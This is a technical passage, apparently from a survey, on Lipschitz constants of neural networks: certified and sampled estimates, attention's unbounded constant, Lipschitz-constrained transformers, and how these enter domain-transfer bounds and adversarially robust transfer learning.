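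All the figures above for LipSDP and ECLipsE use Euclidean distance, and converting them to another distance makes them less accurate. For a 784-pixel image, measuring input distance by the largest change in any pixel instead multiplies the limit by √784 = 28. Constants for distances between graphs need separate arguments.

### A certified limit inside a transfer bound

A transfer bound still holds if a certified upper limit replaces the true constant. The limit depends only on the weights, so computing it requires no target data. If the limit is ten times too high, the transfer term is also ten times too high.

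Raising the limit K on the allowed models never increases the joint error ω. In the earlier example with a shift of 0.2, the correct model has a constant of 1, which gives a bound of 0.4. If the best certified limit for this model were 2, setting K = 2 would keep ω at zero but raise the bound to 0.8.

Part of this loss is avoidable. The transfer term has a factor of 2 because it covers both the trained model and the ideal model that defines ω. Only the trained model needs a certificate, since nobody has to build the ideal one. If L is the trained model's certified limit and K is the limit chosen for the ideal model, the same proof gives a transfer term of (L + K)·W1. With L = 2 and K = 1, the bound in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

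For real networks, L is usually so large that this saving barely matters. Xu and Sivaranjani trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons to recognise handwritten digits, and calculated upper limits on its local Lipschitz constant around individual images. In a ball of radius 1/2, the limit was 78.7 for every image, which suggests that the ball was already too large for local information to help. Adding a softmax halves the limit to about 39. The transfer term 2·39·W1 is then below 1 only if W1 is below about 0.013. Changing one of the 784 pixels by 1.3 per cent of its range in every image shifts the distribution by that much.

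On smaller balls, of radius 1/256, the limits were roughly 15 to 20. These are useless for transfer, because a local limit would have to hold on a region that contains both a source input and the target input that the optimal plan pairs it with. Changing a single pixel from black to white moves an image by a distance of 1, well outside even the ball of radius 1/2.

Where possible, one limit should cover the whole network, because multiplying separate limits for f and g adds slack. A separate limit for g is still useful in the feature version of the bound, 2·C_g·(W1 between features), which needs only C_g. The discriminator g is often small. If it is one linear layer followed by a sigmoid, its constant is exactly a quarter of the length of its weight vector, so no semidefinite programme is needed, however large f is. The remaining difficulty is in W1 between features and ω_f.

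A lower certified limit does not prove that the constant itself is lower. A linear layer and a pair of ReLUs can both output x, but the certified limit is 1 for the layer and 2 for the pair. Training that lowers the limit may therefore leave the function as steep as before, and it can also reduce accuracy. When Fazlyab and colleagues strengthened the training that makes digit classifiers resistant to small input changes, both the certified limits and the accuracy fell.

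## Measured constants of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer

The certified methods handle a few thousand neurons, far fewer than an ordinary image classifier has. For larger networks, Khromov and Singh computed a crude upper bound and a sampled lower bound on the Lipschitz constant and tracked both during training. The largest were ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Both were trained to classify ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

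### The lower and upper limits

The lower limit is the largest spectral norm of the network's Jacobian over a sample of inputs.

One could also estimate the Lipschitz constant directly from its definition, as the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over pairs of training inputs. On a small network, the largest Jacobian norm was 19.4 late in training, while the largest ratio was only 8.8. The ratio is smaller because two training inputs usually lie far apart, and it averages out the changes in slope along the line between them.

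The upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, where a residual block counts as 1 plus the constant of its residual branch. Pooling layers count as 1, although ResNet-50's first pooling layer has overlapping patches and a constant of up to 2. This factor is small compared with the gap described below.

The toy classifier of points on a square, for which dense sampling gave a value close to the lower limit, has two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained on 45 points. When Khromov and Singh extended the sampling to a square with four times the area, the largest slope was again 144.2, so they found no steeper slope away from the data in this test.

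### Growth during training

Khromov and Singh next trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a set of 4,000 short signals in ten classes. The table shows how much each limit grew between the random starting weights and the end of training.

| Neurons in the hidden layer | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63 times | 66 times |
| 65,536 | 40 times | 10 times |

Some theories of very wide networks assume that a trained network behaves much like its linear approximation around the starting weights. Even at a width of 65,536, the Lipschitz constant after training far exceeds its value before training, although this growth does not directly test the assumption.

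The true constant could still have been far above the lower bound, so they added the test signals and a million mixtures of two signals to the sample. The largest slope over this bigger set stayed much closer to the lower bound than to the product.

Training on more data also made the networks steeper. With m training examples, the lower limit grew like m^0.37 and the product like m^0.53. The lower limit is a maximum over sampled points, so it tends to rise as points are added, but the average Jacobian norm also grew like m^0.36, so the function itself had become steeper. This fits Nagarajan and Kolter's finding that norm-based bounds can grow with the sample size.

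### Forty orders of magnitude on ImageNet

For ResNet-50, the two limits end up about 40 orders of magnitude apart. An average overestimate of 6.3 times per layer across 50 layers would produce this gap. The product is already about 10²⁷ before training starts. Trends fitted to the last third of training imply that the product grew about 19-fold between epochs 60 and 90, while the lower limit grew by about 22 per cent.

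This wide gap could mean that the sample missed much steeper regions. Khromov and Singh tested this on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They took the 1,000 photographs with the largest Jacobian norms and averaged them in pairs, pixel by pixel, which gave a million mixed pictures. The Jacobian norms at these mixtures were higher than at ordinary photographs, but by less than a factor of 2. Mixtures of photographs are a narrow choice of inputs, but the test gave no evidence of a constant near the product.

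The lower bound depends on the size of the sample. For ResNet-18, Khromov and Singh drew 1,000 random subsets of each size and averaged the results.

| Photographs in the sample | Largest Jacobian norm |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 220.5 |
| 100,000 | 235.0 |
| 200,000 | 249.3 |
| 400,000 | 262.2 |
| All, about 1.2 million | about 279 |

Each doubling of the sample, up to 200,000 photographs, adds about 14 to the sampled constant, with no sign of levelling off. A larger collection of similar photographs would probably raise the constant further, but slowly. Two networks' sampled constants are therefore comparable only if the samples are the same size.

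Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Each ImageNet Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and a full estimate covers 1.2 million of them, one per image. According to Khromov and Singh, a full estimate for one checkpoint takes almost as much computation as the whole training run. Training takes about 106,000 steps on 1,024 images each, or 109 million single-image passes through the network, so the same amount of computation allows about 90 passes per image for the Jacobian norms. Building a whole Jacobian takes 1,000 passes, one per class, but power iteration needs only about two per round. Stopping it early underestimates the norm, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

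To limit computation, Khromov and Singh used 200,000 photographs for ResNet-50 and 50,000 for the vision transformer, a 12-layer network that they trained only once. Standard attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant, so the transformer has no upper limit to report and the sampled value is the only figure available.

### Double descent

As a network gets larger, its test error often falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak occurs near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can only just fit every training example. The classical expectation includes only the first fall and the rise, which it attributes to large networks fitting accidents of the training data.

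Khromov and Singh found the same shape in the Lipschitz constant. They trained convolutional networks of increasing width, each until it stopped improving. On CIFAR-100, with its classes merged into 20 groups, both limits rose up to the threshold and then fell, as the test loss did. The next table gives sampled constants for one run on CIFAR-10. Its last column comes from adversarial images, which are training images with small changes chosen to mislead the network.

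| Width | At the training images | At adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 140 |
| 7 | 634 | 658 |
| 10 | 756 | 739 |
| 20 | 172 | 173 |
| 30 | 124 | 129 |
| 40 | 106 | 102 |

The sampled constant peaks close to the width at which the network has as many weights as there are training images, which is between 11 and 12. Widening the network from 10 to 40 cut the constant to a seventh, although training did not penalise it. The networks of widths 5 and 20 have similar constants for different reasons. The narrower network is too small to fit its data, while the wider one is large enough to fit them smoothly.

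The adversarial images raised the sampled constant in only three of the six networks, and by less than 5 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the attack searches for inputs with a large error, not for points where the network is steep. Searching for steep points directly is difficult in a ReLU network because the Jacobian is constant on each linear piece, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction to follow.

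Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, reached the same result independently. They varied the width of convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20 per cent of the training labels wrong. Their "empirical Lipschitz constant" and the product over the layers both peaked near the interpolation threshold. In Khromov and Singh's networks on MNIST1D, however, the product rose again at the largest widths.

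Gamba and colleagues also offer an explanation. Inputs and first-layer weights enter a network only through their product, so if small changes to the weights hardly alter the output, small changes to the input hardly alter it either. They prove that the average squared slope with respect to the weights limits the average squared slope with respect to the input. In their experiments, the weights of nearly every layer moved furthest from their starting values at the threshold. Networks of that size take a long time to fit the last few examples, and their slopes keep growing during that time, whereas wide networks fit the data quickly and then change little.

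The theorem bounds an average over the training inputs but does not bound the steepest slope. In the experiments, the constant and the test error peak together on one distribution, which does not establish that lowering the constant by other means would lower the error.

### Wrong labels

Khromov and Singh shuffled between 0 and 100 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained networks of 15 widths on each version. For a given network, the Lipschitz constant rose with the share of shuffled labels at first and then fell. It peaked at a higher share in larger networks, and very wide networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones.

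They explain the fall with an example. Suppose the label is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, and then noise makes the label independent of the number. A network too small to memorise the examples does best by predicting 0 everywhere, and this function has a Lipschitz constant of zero. In a transfer bound, such a network would have a transfer term of zero and a large source risk. A falling constant can therefore mean that training has failed.

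### Measurements away from the training data

A transfer bound needs a constant that holds for source inputs, target inputs and the region between them. Khromov and Singh tested out-of-distribution inputs by adding random noise of varying strength to the MNIST1D signals, and the lower limit hardly changed. This test covers little of the required region, because the noisy signals surround the source data, whereas a real target domain may lie elsewhere. For example, the source may consist of snapshots and the target of product photographs.

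Gamba and colleagues measured slopes further from the training data, in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent wrong labels. Slopes on test images, images with strong random changes and pure noise stayed close to those on the training images. But their empirical constant is a root-mean-square average over the sample. If a network has slope 1 at 99 per cent of inputs and slope 100 at the rest, this average is about 10, while the Lipschitz constant is at least 100. The measurements therefore show that typical slopes do not grow sharply on unfamiliar inputs, but not how large the steepest slopes become.

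Even a perfect measurement of the Lipschitz constant on both domains can be too low for the transfer bound, because the network may be steepest in the gap between them. Suppose the source inputs lie between 0 and 1, the target inputs lie between 1.1 and 2.1, and every true label is 0. A network outputs 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 by x = 1.1 and stays there. Its slope is zero throughout both domains, so the sampled constant is 0. Putting 0 into the bound gives a target risk of at most 0, but the true target risk is 1.

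Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, derive a bound that shows what is needed here. They pair source examples with target examples. The average errors on the two domains then differ by at most the sum of two terms:

- the error's Lipschitz constant in the input, times the average distance between paired inputs;
- its constant in the label, times the average distance between paired labels.

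The argument applies the input constant only to the paired points. In the example, pairing each x with x + 1.1 gives an output change of 1 over a distance of 1.1, a ratio of 0.91. Multiplying this ratio by the distance gives 1, which equals the increase in risk. Ratios over pairs underestimated the constant within one training set, but they detect a jump between domains that Jacobians miss.

When the error is the absolute gap between score and label, the average change in score over the pairs can replace both the constant and the distance. Computing this average requires no target labels, although the label term still requires them. Sampling also estimates an average far more reliably than a maximum.

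### What each limit makes of a transfer term

With W1 = 0.1, the transfer term 2·K·W1 is below 1 only if K is below 5. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) provides a network small enough that sampled, exact and certified values can be compared. It has two hidden layers of 20 neurons and distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. In each row of the table, W1 uses the same distance as the constant.

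| Network | How the constant was obtained | Constant | Transfer term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy classifier | Dense sampling | 144.2 | 29 |
| Toy classifier | Product over the layers | 389.1 | 78 |
| Digit network | 150,000 random samples | 277.2 | 55 |
| Digit network | Exact computation | 349.7 | 70 |
| Digit network | LipSDP, certified | 479.5 | 96 |
| ResNet-18 | All training photographs | about 279 | 56 |
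| ResNet-50 before training | Product over the layers | about 10²⁷ | about 2 × 10²⁶ |

None of these terms gives a useful bound on an error between 0 and 1. The constants for the toy classifier and the two ResNets are also for raw class scores, while the theorem needs a score between 0 and 1. A final softmax at least halves them, and Khromov and Singh found that it greatly reduced the sampled constant of a small network. Part of that drop may be misleading, because the softmax is nearly flat where the network is confident, as it usually is at its training inputs, and steep near the boundaries between classes.

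The case for sampled values is that they describe the function the network computes on realistic inputs. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) prefers them because a network's inputs cover only a small part of the input space. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) adds that a single pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large even if the function is almost flat everywhere else. Khromov and Singh found that penalising the sampled constant of a small network improved its test loss, although the product over the layers hardly changed.

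Sampled constants can be too small, and a bound that uses too small a constant is not proven. Dividing the digit network's output by 100 divides all three of its constants by 100, which brings the transfer term down to 0.55 with the sampled constant, 0.70 with the exact one and 0.96 with the certified one. The certified constant gives the loosest of these terms, but it is valid. The sampled constant gives the smallest, but it is unproven because the exact constant is 26 per cent higher. Nazarov and colleagues also tried sampling more often where slopes were large or varied, and their estimate was still 17 per cent short of the exact constant.

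More samples help little in high dimensions. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the chance that n random samples miss the constant by more than δ by 3·exp(−n·κ·δ^(2d−1)), where d is the number of input dimensions and κ depends on d. With δ = 0.1, each extra dimension multiplies the required n by 100, apart from the change in κ. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states more generally that without sampling every input, one can estimate a lower limit on the constant but no upper limit.

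A large gap between a sampled lower bound and a certified upper bound does not show which one is far from the true Lipschitz constant. On a digit network with five hidden layers, Nazarov and colleagues found a lower bound of 94 by sampling and certified an upper bound of 429, which they call very loose. The exact method ran out of time on this network, so the true constant could be anywhere between the two.

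The true Lipschitz constant is at least as large as any sampled value, and so is every valid upper bound. If the sampled value already makes the transfer term exceed 1, no tighter certificate for the same network and distance can make that term informative. For ResNet-18's raw scores at W1 = 0.1, the term is at least 56. For networks like ResNet-50, tighter certification could close most of the gap of 40 orders of magnitude and still leave the bound useless unless training also makes the function less steep.

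## Transformers trained with an enforced constant

Training can keep a network's Lipschitz constant below a limit chosen in advance by enforcing that limit at every update, whereas certifying a finished network leaves its constant unchanged. For a chain of linear layers and ReLUs, controlling the spectral norm of each weight matrix is enough. Transformers also need a change of design, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

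### Why standard attention has no finite constant

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector. In self-attention, the output for each token is a weighted average of all the token vectors. The layer computes the dot product of the token's vector with every vector in the sequence, and a softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. Learned matrices also multiply the vectors, but a simple example can use the identity matrix in their place.

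Take three tokens with one coordinate each, x, a and −a. The output for the first token is

(x·e^(x²) + a·e^(ax) − a·e^(−ax)) ÷ (e^(x²) + e^(ax) + e^(−ax)).

At x = 0 the three weights are equal and the output is 0. The numerator has slope 1 + 2a² there and the denominator is 3, so the output's derivative with respect to x is (1 + 2a²)/3. This is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100. With a = 10, moving x from 0 to 0.01 increases the weight on 10, decreases the weight on −10, and changes the output by 0.67.

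Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention is not Lipschitz when its inputs are unbounded. When one token is zero, the layer's derivative contains the variance of the tokens, which can be arbitrarily large. Adding bias terms does not make the layer Lipschitz.

An infinite Lipschitz constant K makes the transfer term 2·K·W1 infinite whenever source and target differ. A transfer bound for a standard transformer therefore requires a bounded set of inputs that contains both domains, with K measured on that set. If the tokens in the example lie between −R and R, K is at least 1/3 + 2R²/3, so doubling R roughly quadruples this lower bound. With R = 10 and W1 = 0.01, the transfer term is at least 1.3.

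The Lipschitz constant of attention can also grow with the length of the text. On any bounded set, it is at most proportional to the square root of the number of tokens, according to *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023). This rate is tight for texts of reasonable length, so a text four times as long can double the constant.

A language model has a finite vocabulary, so the inputs to its first layer are bounded. But Kim and colleagues point out that the range of inputs to each later layer depends on the weights of the layers before it. Bounding the Lipschitz constant of the whole network therefore requires tracking how large each layer's inputs can become.

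### Layers with a known constant

A chain of layers that each have constant 1 has a constant of at most 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe chaining such layers as by far the most common way to build a network with a known constant. These networks are mainly used to certify that small changes to an input cannot change the predicted class. For Euclidean distance, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2 times the constant, which improves on the factor of 2 in the earlier margin argument.

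There are several ways to bring a weight matrix under a limit. The table shows four of them applied, with a limit of 1, to a matrix that stretches three perpendicular directions by 3, 2 and 0.5.

| Method | Effect on the matrix | Stretches afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Divides it by its spectral norm | 1, 0.67, 0.17 |
| Spectral hammer | Resets only the largest stretch | 1, 2, 0.5 |
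| Spectral cap | Lowers every stretch above the limit | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Orthogonalisation | Sets every stretch to 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Spectral normalisation takes little compute because power iteration finds the spectral norm, but it also shrinks singular values that were already within the limit. Spectral hammering lowers only the largest singular value, so it can leave the matrix above the limit, as it does here, if several singular values exceed it.

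An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so signals do not shrink as they pass through many layers. One can build such a matrix by learning a skew-symmetric matrix, whose transpose is its negative, and taking its matrix exponential. In two dimensions this gives a rotation. The Cayley transform also turns skew-symmetric matrices into orthogonal ones, but Luo and colleagues note that it cannot produce a matrix with −1 among its eigenvalues, such as a half-turn. Björck's method instead moves an ordinary matrix step by step towards the nearest orthogonal one.

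With two ReLUs, the product of the spectral norms for |x| was 2, although the true constant is 1. Changing the activation function to GroupSort, which sorts its inputs in pairs, removes this gap. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2. The result is |x|, and both layers have spectral norm 1.

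*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal layers to train image classifiers with one to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Each update multiplies a weight matrix by a small rotation, which keeps the matrix orthogonal apart from rounding and approximation errors. A correction removes these errors once per epoch. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose by up to 8 per cent over earlier networks of this kind. This is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a guarantee that the prediction stays the same within that radius.

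LipNeXt does not use attention, because attention's Lipschitz constant is not simple to control. It mixes information between neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some features one position sideways, up or down. Hu and colleagues prove that, among convolutions that treat each feature separately and wrap around at the edges, only shifts (with or without a change of sign) preserve all distances.

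### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues keep attention but replace the dot product. In their L2 attention, the weight that one token gives another falls with the squared distance between them. For the tokens 0, a and −a, the slope becomes

(1 + 4a²·e^(−a²)) ÷ (1 + 2·e^(−a²)),

which is 1.42 for a = 1 and 1.00 for a = 10, and never exceeds 1.65. Distant tokens now get almost no weight, so they can no longer pull the output from one side to the other. The constant is finite for all inputs only if the layer uses the same learned matrix for both tokens in each comparison. Kim and colleagues' upper limit still grows with the length of the text, roughly like its logarithm if distance is the largest change in any coordinate.

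The design was tested on predicting text character by character. The table gives the test loss (lower is better) for transformers trained with a fixed learning rate. In the last row, each attention layer was also divided by an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, so that the constant is at most 1.

| Attention | 2 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.061 | 1.017 | training failed |
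| L2 | 1.168 | 1.024 | 1.027 |
| L2, constant at most 1 | 1.246 | 1.079 | 1.029 |

The constraint costs accuracy in shallow networks, but it keeps training stable, and extra layers then recover most of the loss.

A transformer can have a Lipschitz constant above 1 even if each attention layer is constrained to at most 1, because the residual connection raises each layer's bound to 2. Sixteen such layers give a bound of 65,536 before counting any other layer.

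### Limiting the weights during training

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, set out to limit the whole transformer throughout training. They make these changes to the architecture:

- **Averaging instead of adding.** With N residual connections, each computes (1 − 1/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x). If the block has a constant of at most 1, so does the result.
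- **Rescaled attention.** They divide the dot products by the length d of the vectors instead of the usual √d, and scale the layer's output by 1/3. The attention step then has a constant of at most 1 if its inputs have size 1 or less.
- **Rescaled activation.** They use the GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and divide it by 1.1289, its steepest slope.
- **No layer normalisation.** This common operation divides each token by its own spread, so it is extremely steep for tokens whose coordinates are nearly equal.

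The training method also caps the weights after every update. Muon, a recent optimiser, produces updates whose spectral norm never exceeds the learning rate, so a matrix's spectral norm can grow by at most that much before the next cap. With Muon, even ordinary weight decay guarantees a bound, and a decay strength of 0.1 keeps the spectral norm at or below 10. The more common AdamW does not limit the size of its updates in this way.

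In 2,400 training runs on small image classifiers and small transformers, Muon reached lower losses at lower Lipschitz limits than AdamW. Among the capping methods, spectral normalisation and spectral capping performed best at a given limit. Of two image classifiers with about 45 per cent accuracy, the one with a limit of 15.2 lost accuracy more slowly than the one with a limit of 7,618.8 as adversarial changes to the images grew. The two were trained with different optimisers, however, so the limit was not the only difference between them.

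Transformers with a small enforced Lipschitz constant can do well on a small task. One with about 2 million parameters and a limit below 2 predicted the next character in the works of Shakespeare correctly 60 per cent of the time. Its loss was 1.29, against 1.47 for a published baseline that was larger and trained for longer, but may not have been carefully tuned. A limit of 6.02 gave the best loss, 1.20.

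### From 10 to 10²⁶⁴

The larger test used a 145-million-parameter transformer and internet text. The baseline comes from a public contest to train such a model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Cap on weight norms | Upper limit on the constant | Accuracy | Loss | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 3.280 | 0.7 billion |
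| New design | none | none | training failed | – | 0.7 billion |
| New design, normalised | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 | 0.7 billion |
| New design, hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 3.810 | 0.7 billion |
| New design, soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 3.567 | 0.7 billion |
| New design, normalised | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 3.280 | 2.8 billion |

The model with a Lipschitz limit of 10 has a perplexity of about 156, equivalent to a uniform choice among 156 tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. The model with an extremely large limit matches the baseline, but it needed four times as much training text.

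The bound becomes so large because an attention layer's Lipschitz constant can grow like s² when its inputs can reach size s, as in the example with 0, a and −a. With weight norms of 16, each fully connected block can enlarge the signal about tenfold in the worst case. After eleven blocks, the calculation must allow for signals about 10¹¹ times larger, so the bound for the next attention layer is around 10²².

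In practice, growth is far smaller than this. Over 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ limit was 160, against 148,480 in the baseline. The true constant on realistic text is therefore probably far below the limit, though it cannot be determined from the size of the activations.

The published formula also mistakenly divides the constant of each fully connected block by 1.1289, although the rescaled activation already accounts for that factor. Correcting this could raise the limit by a factor of about 4 over twelve such blocks, which is negligible compared with 10²⁶⁴.

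Even the limit of 10 only weakly constrains individual scores, because Newhouse and colleagues measure a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. The output has one score for each of about 50,000 possible tokens. If only one score changes, it can change by up to 10·√50,000, or about 2,200, per unit of input distance. After the softmax, the corresponding limit for the probability of a single token is roughly 790.

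With K = 790, the transfer term is below 1 only if W1 is below about 0.0006. The input vectors have norm 1, so two unrelated tokens are about 1.4 apart. A W1 that small means that fewer than one pair in 2,000 could differ by even a single token when source texts are paired as closely as possible with target texts.

### Accuracy, temperature and the constant

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that a small constant does not make a network less capable of classification, although the drop from 39.4 to 21.2 per cent suggests that it does. Dividing the scores of a network with constant L by L gives a network with constant 1 that picks the same class for every input. They also prove that some function with constant 1 can reproduce the boundary between any two classes, however jagged. As a demonstration, they trained a network with constant 1 to 99.96 per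 cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels.

A cap on the Lipschitz constant can raise the training loss without reducing accuracy. With labels of −1 and 1, the usual classification loss for a score f(x) and label y is ln(1 + e^(−τ·y·f(x))), where the temperature τ is normally 1. If the only inputs are −1 and 1 and each label equals its input, f(x) = W·x classifies both correctly for every positive W, but its loss keeps falling as W grows, so unconstrained training drives the constant towards infinity. If the constant may not exceed 1, the best choice is f(x) = x, which has perfect accuracy and a loss of 0.31 at τ = 1 and 0.00005 at τ = 10.

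Béthune and colleagues conclude that the poor reputation of these networks is partly due to the default temperature τ. With a suitable temperature, a small network reached 88.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. A high τ fits the training data more closely but needs more examples to close the gap between training and test accuracy. A low τ gives larger certified radii and a smaller gap, but lower accuracy.

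In a transfer bound, however, the temperature τ affects the Lipschitz constant. The bound applies to a score between 0 and 1, here the sigmoid of τ·f(x), whose constant can be as large as τ/4. The transfer term is therefore τ·W1/2. In the example with two inputs and W1 = 0.1, the source risk and the transfer term add up to 0.32 at τ = 1, 0.22 at τ = 4 and 0.50 at τ = 10, excluding the joint error.

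Dividing the scores by a huge L does not make the bound useful. The predictions stay the same, but all the probabilities move towards 0.5, so the risk approaches 0.5 and the bound allows an error rate of 100 per cent. Language models have a similar problem because they need useful probabilities as well as the right top choice. The argument also requires a finite L, which standard attention has only on bounded inputs.

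Newhouse and colleagues multiplied the final scores of their most constrained model by 8, which acts like a temperature. They chose these scales by trial and error, and suggest that changing the scale during training might help. Part of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the loss and the scale rather than from a limit on what such a transformer can represent.

### Slopes of language models in use

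Other recent work measures language models without constraining them. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Is Not Enough*, study quantisation, which stores each weight in a few bits to save memory. They use the average size of the loss's gradient with respect to the token vectors as a stand-in for the Lipschitz constant. In LLaMA-2-7B, nearly all tokens had gradients below 0.02, but a few produced large spikes, and the average hides most of their effect.

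The gradients grew as the number of bits fell, and at 3 bits they were noticeably larger although the model's loss had hardly changed. Xu and colleagues then changed the quantisation method so that it also preserves the original gradients. In a heavily quantised version of the model, this raised the average score on nine tasks from 46.03 to 46.67, compared with 62.01 for the original model. Seven scores improved and two fell. Larger gradients may therefore explain part of the damage from quantisation, but preserving the original ones recovered only about 4 per cent of the drop in average score.

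Slopes can also change when further training moves the weights. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ratios of output distance to input distance for 1,000 pairs of examples, at 100 sets of weights around a model's starting point. Both the average and the largest ratio rose gradually with distance from the original weights. The paper presents the largest sampled ratio as an upper bound, although it is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

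## Fine-tuning experiments on smaller constants and transfer

Engineers who reuse a trained network usually have some labelled target examples, so they keep the feature extractor f and train a new discriminator g on top of it. The transfer bounds above use the same g in both domains, so a new g can repair some of the failures those bounds allow for. In the example of Zhao and colleagues, where matching features had opposite labels in source and target, the new g would only have to swap the two labels. Success after fine-tuning then depends on whether f still separates the target classes, and several experiments test whether a less sensitive f does so better.

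### Adversarially trained ImageNet networks

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small input changes. For each training image, it searches all images within a Euclidean distance ε for the one with the highest loss, and trains on that image instead. Networks trained this way are called robust. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained four sizes of residual network on ImageNet, with and without adversarial training, and transferred them to 12 other image datasets. They either trained only a new linear layer on top of f (fixed-feature transfer) or updated all the weights (full-network transfer). The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

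| Target images | Fixed features: standard | Fixed features: robust | Full network: standard | Full network: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
| Aircraft | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
| Food | 65.73 | 69.32 | 88.61 | 89.10 |
| Pets | 91.92 | 92.08 | 94.43 | 94.36 |
| Average of all 12 | 68.46 | 73.61 | 86.58 | 87.33 |

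With fixed features, the robust networks did better on all 12 collections, though by less than 0.3 points on three of them. Updating all the weights shrank the average gain from 5.2 points to 0.8.

Robust networks transferred better although they were less accurate on the task they were trained on. For one architecture, adversarial training with ε = 3 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.66 to 56.78 per cent and raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 96.08 to 97.27 per cent. Among robust networks with the same ε, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also transferred better. Salman and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, and that adversarial training increases robustness but lowers accuracy.

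With fixed features, the gain was 14 and 21 points on the two CIFAR collections and averaged 2.7 points on the other ten. The best ε was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other collections. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so they lack fine detail when enlarged to ImageNet size. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images of every collection to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, accuracy varied with ε in much the same way across collections. Robust features may therefore help partly because they ignore fine detail that the enlarged images lack.

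Training a network to ignore small changes can also remove detail that a task needs. Salman and colleagues imagine a task where a single pixel, equal to 0 or δ, determines the class. A standard network can separate the classes for any δ, but a network trained to ignore changes of size ε cannot when δ is below ε. In the transfer bound, a score that has to rise from 0 to 1 over a distance δ needs a constant C_f·C_g of at least 1/δ, and capping the constant below that value makes the joint error ω positive.

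Another possible explanation is that adversarial training favours shapes over textures, as Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues observed in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020). They too found better transfer, especially with few target examples. Shape alone probably does not explain the gain, because Salman and colleagues' robust networks transferred better than networks trained on images with altered textures.

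None of this shows that robust networks have small Lipschitz constants, because robustness depends on the margin relative to the constant. Adversarial training also constrains the function only near the training images, and the function can be steep elsewhere.

### Relative transfer loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, argue that regularisation explains these results better than robustness does. Regularisation here means anything that narrows the set of feature extractors training can produce, such as a penalty on large weights. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, had proved that adversarial training on the source improves the features, but Xu and colleagues point out that this theory covers adversarial training only for linear models.

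Their central quantity is the relative transfer loss:

relative transfer loss = (lowest target loss that a new g can reach on top of f) − (source loss of the trained network).

A value of zero means that f serves the target as well as the source. To bound it, Xu and colleagues define a distance d between the two domains. For any fixed f, find the lowest source loss and the lowest target loss that any allowed g can reach, and take the gap between them. The distance d is the largest such gap over all feature extractors that training could produce. It is a pseudometric, since two different domains can be equally easy for every f. The bound is

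target loss after fine-tuning ≤ source loss + d.

The trained network's source loss is at least the lowest source loss achievable with the same f, so the relative transfer loss is at most the gap for that f, which is at most d.

Stronger regularisation leaves fewer feature extractors, so d, the largest gap over them, cannot rise, but the source loss may. Xu and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that for any source and any distribution of target inputs, some labelling of the target makes the two sides equal. That labelling is a worst case, and on a particular target the relative transfer loss can lie far below d and need not fall when d does.

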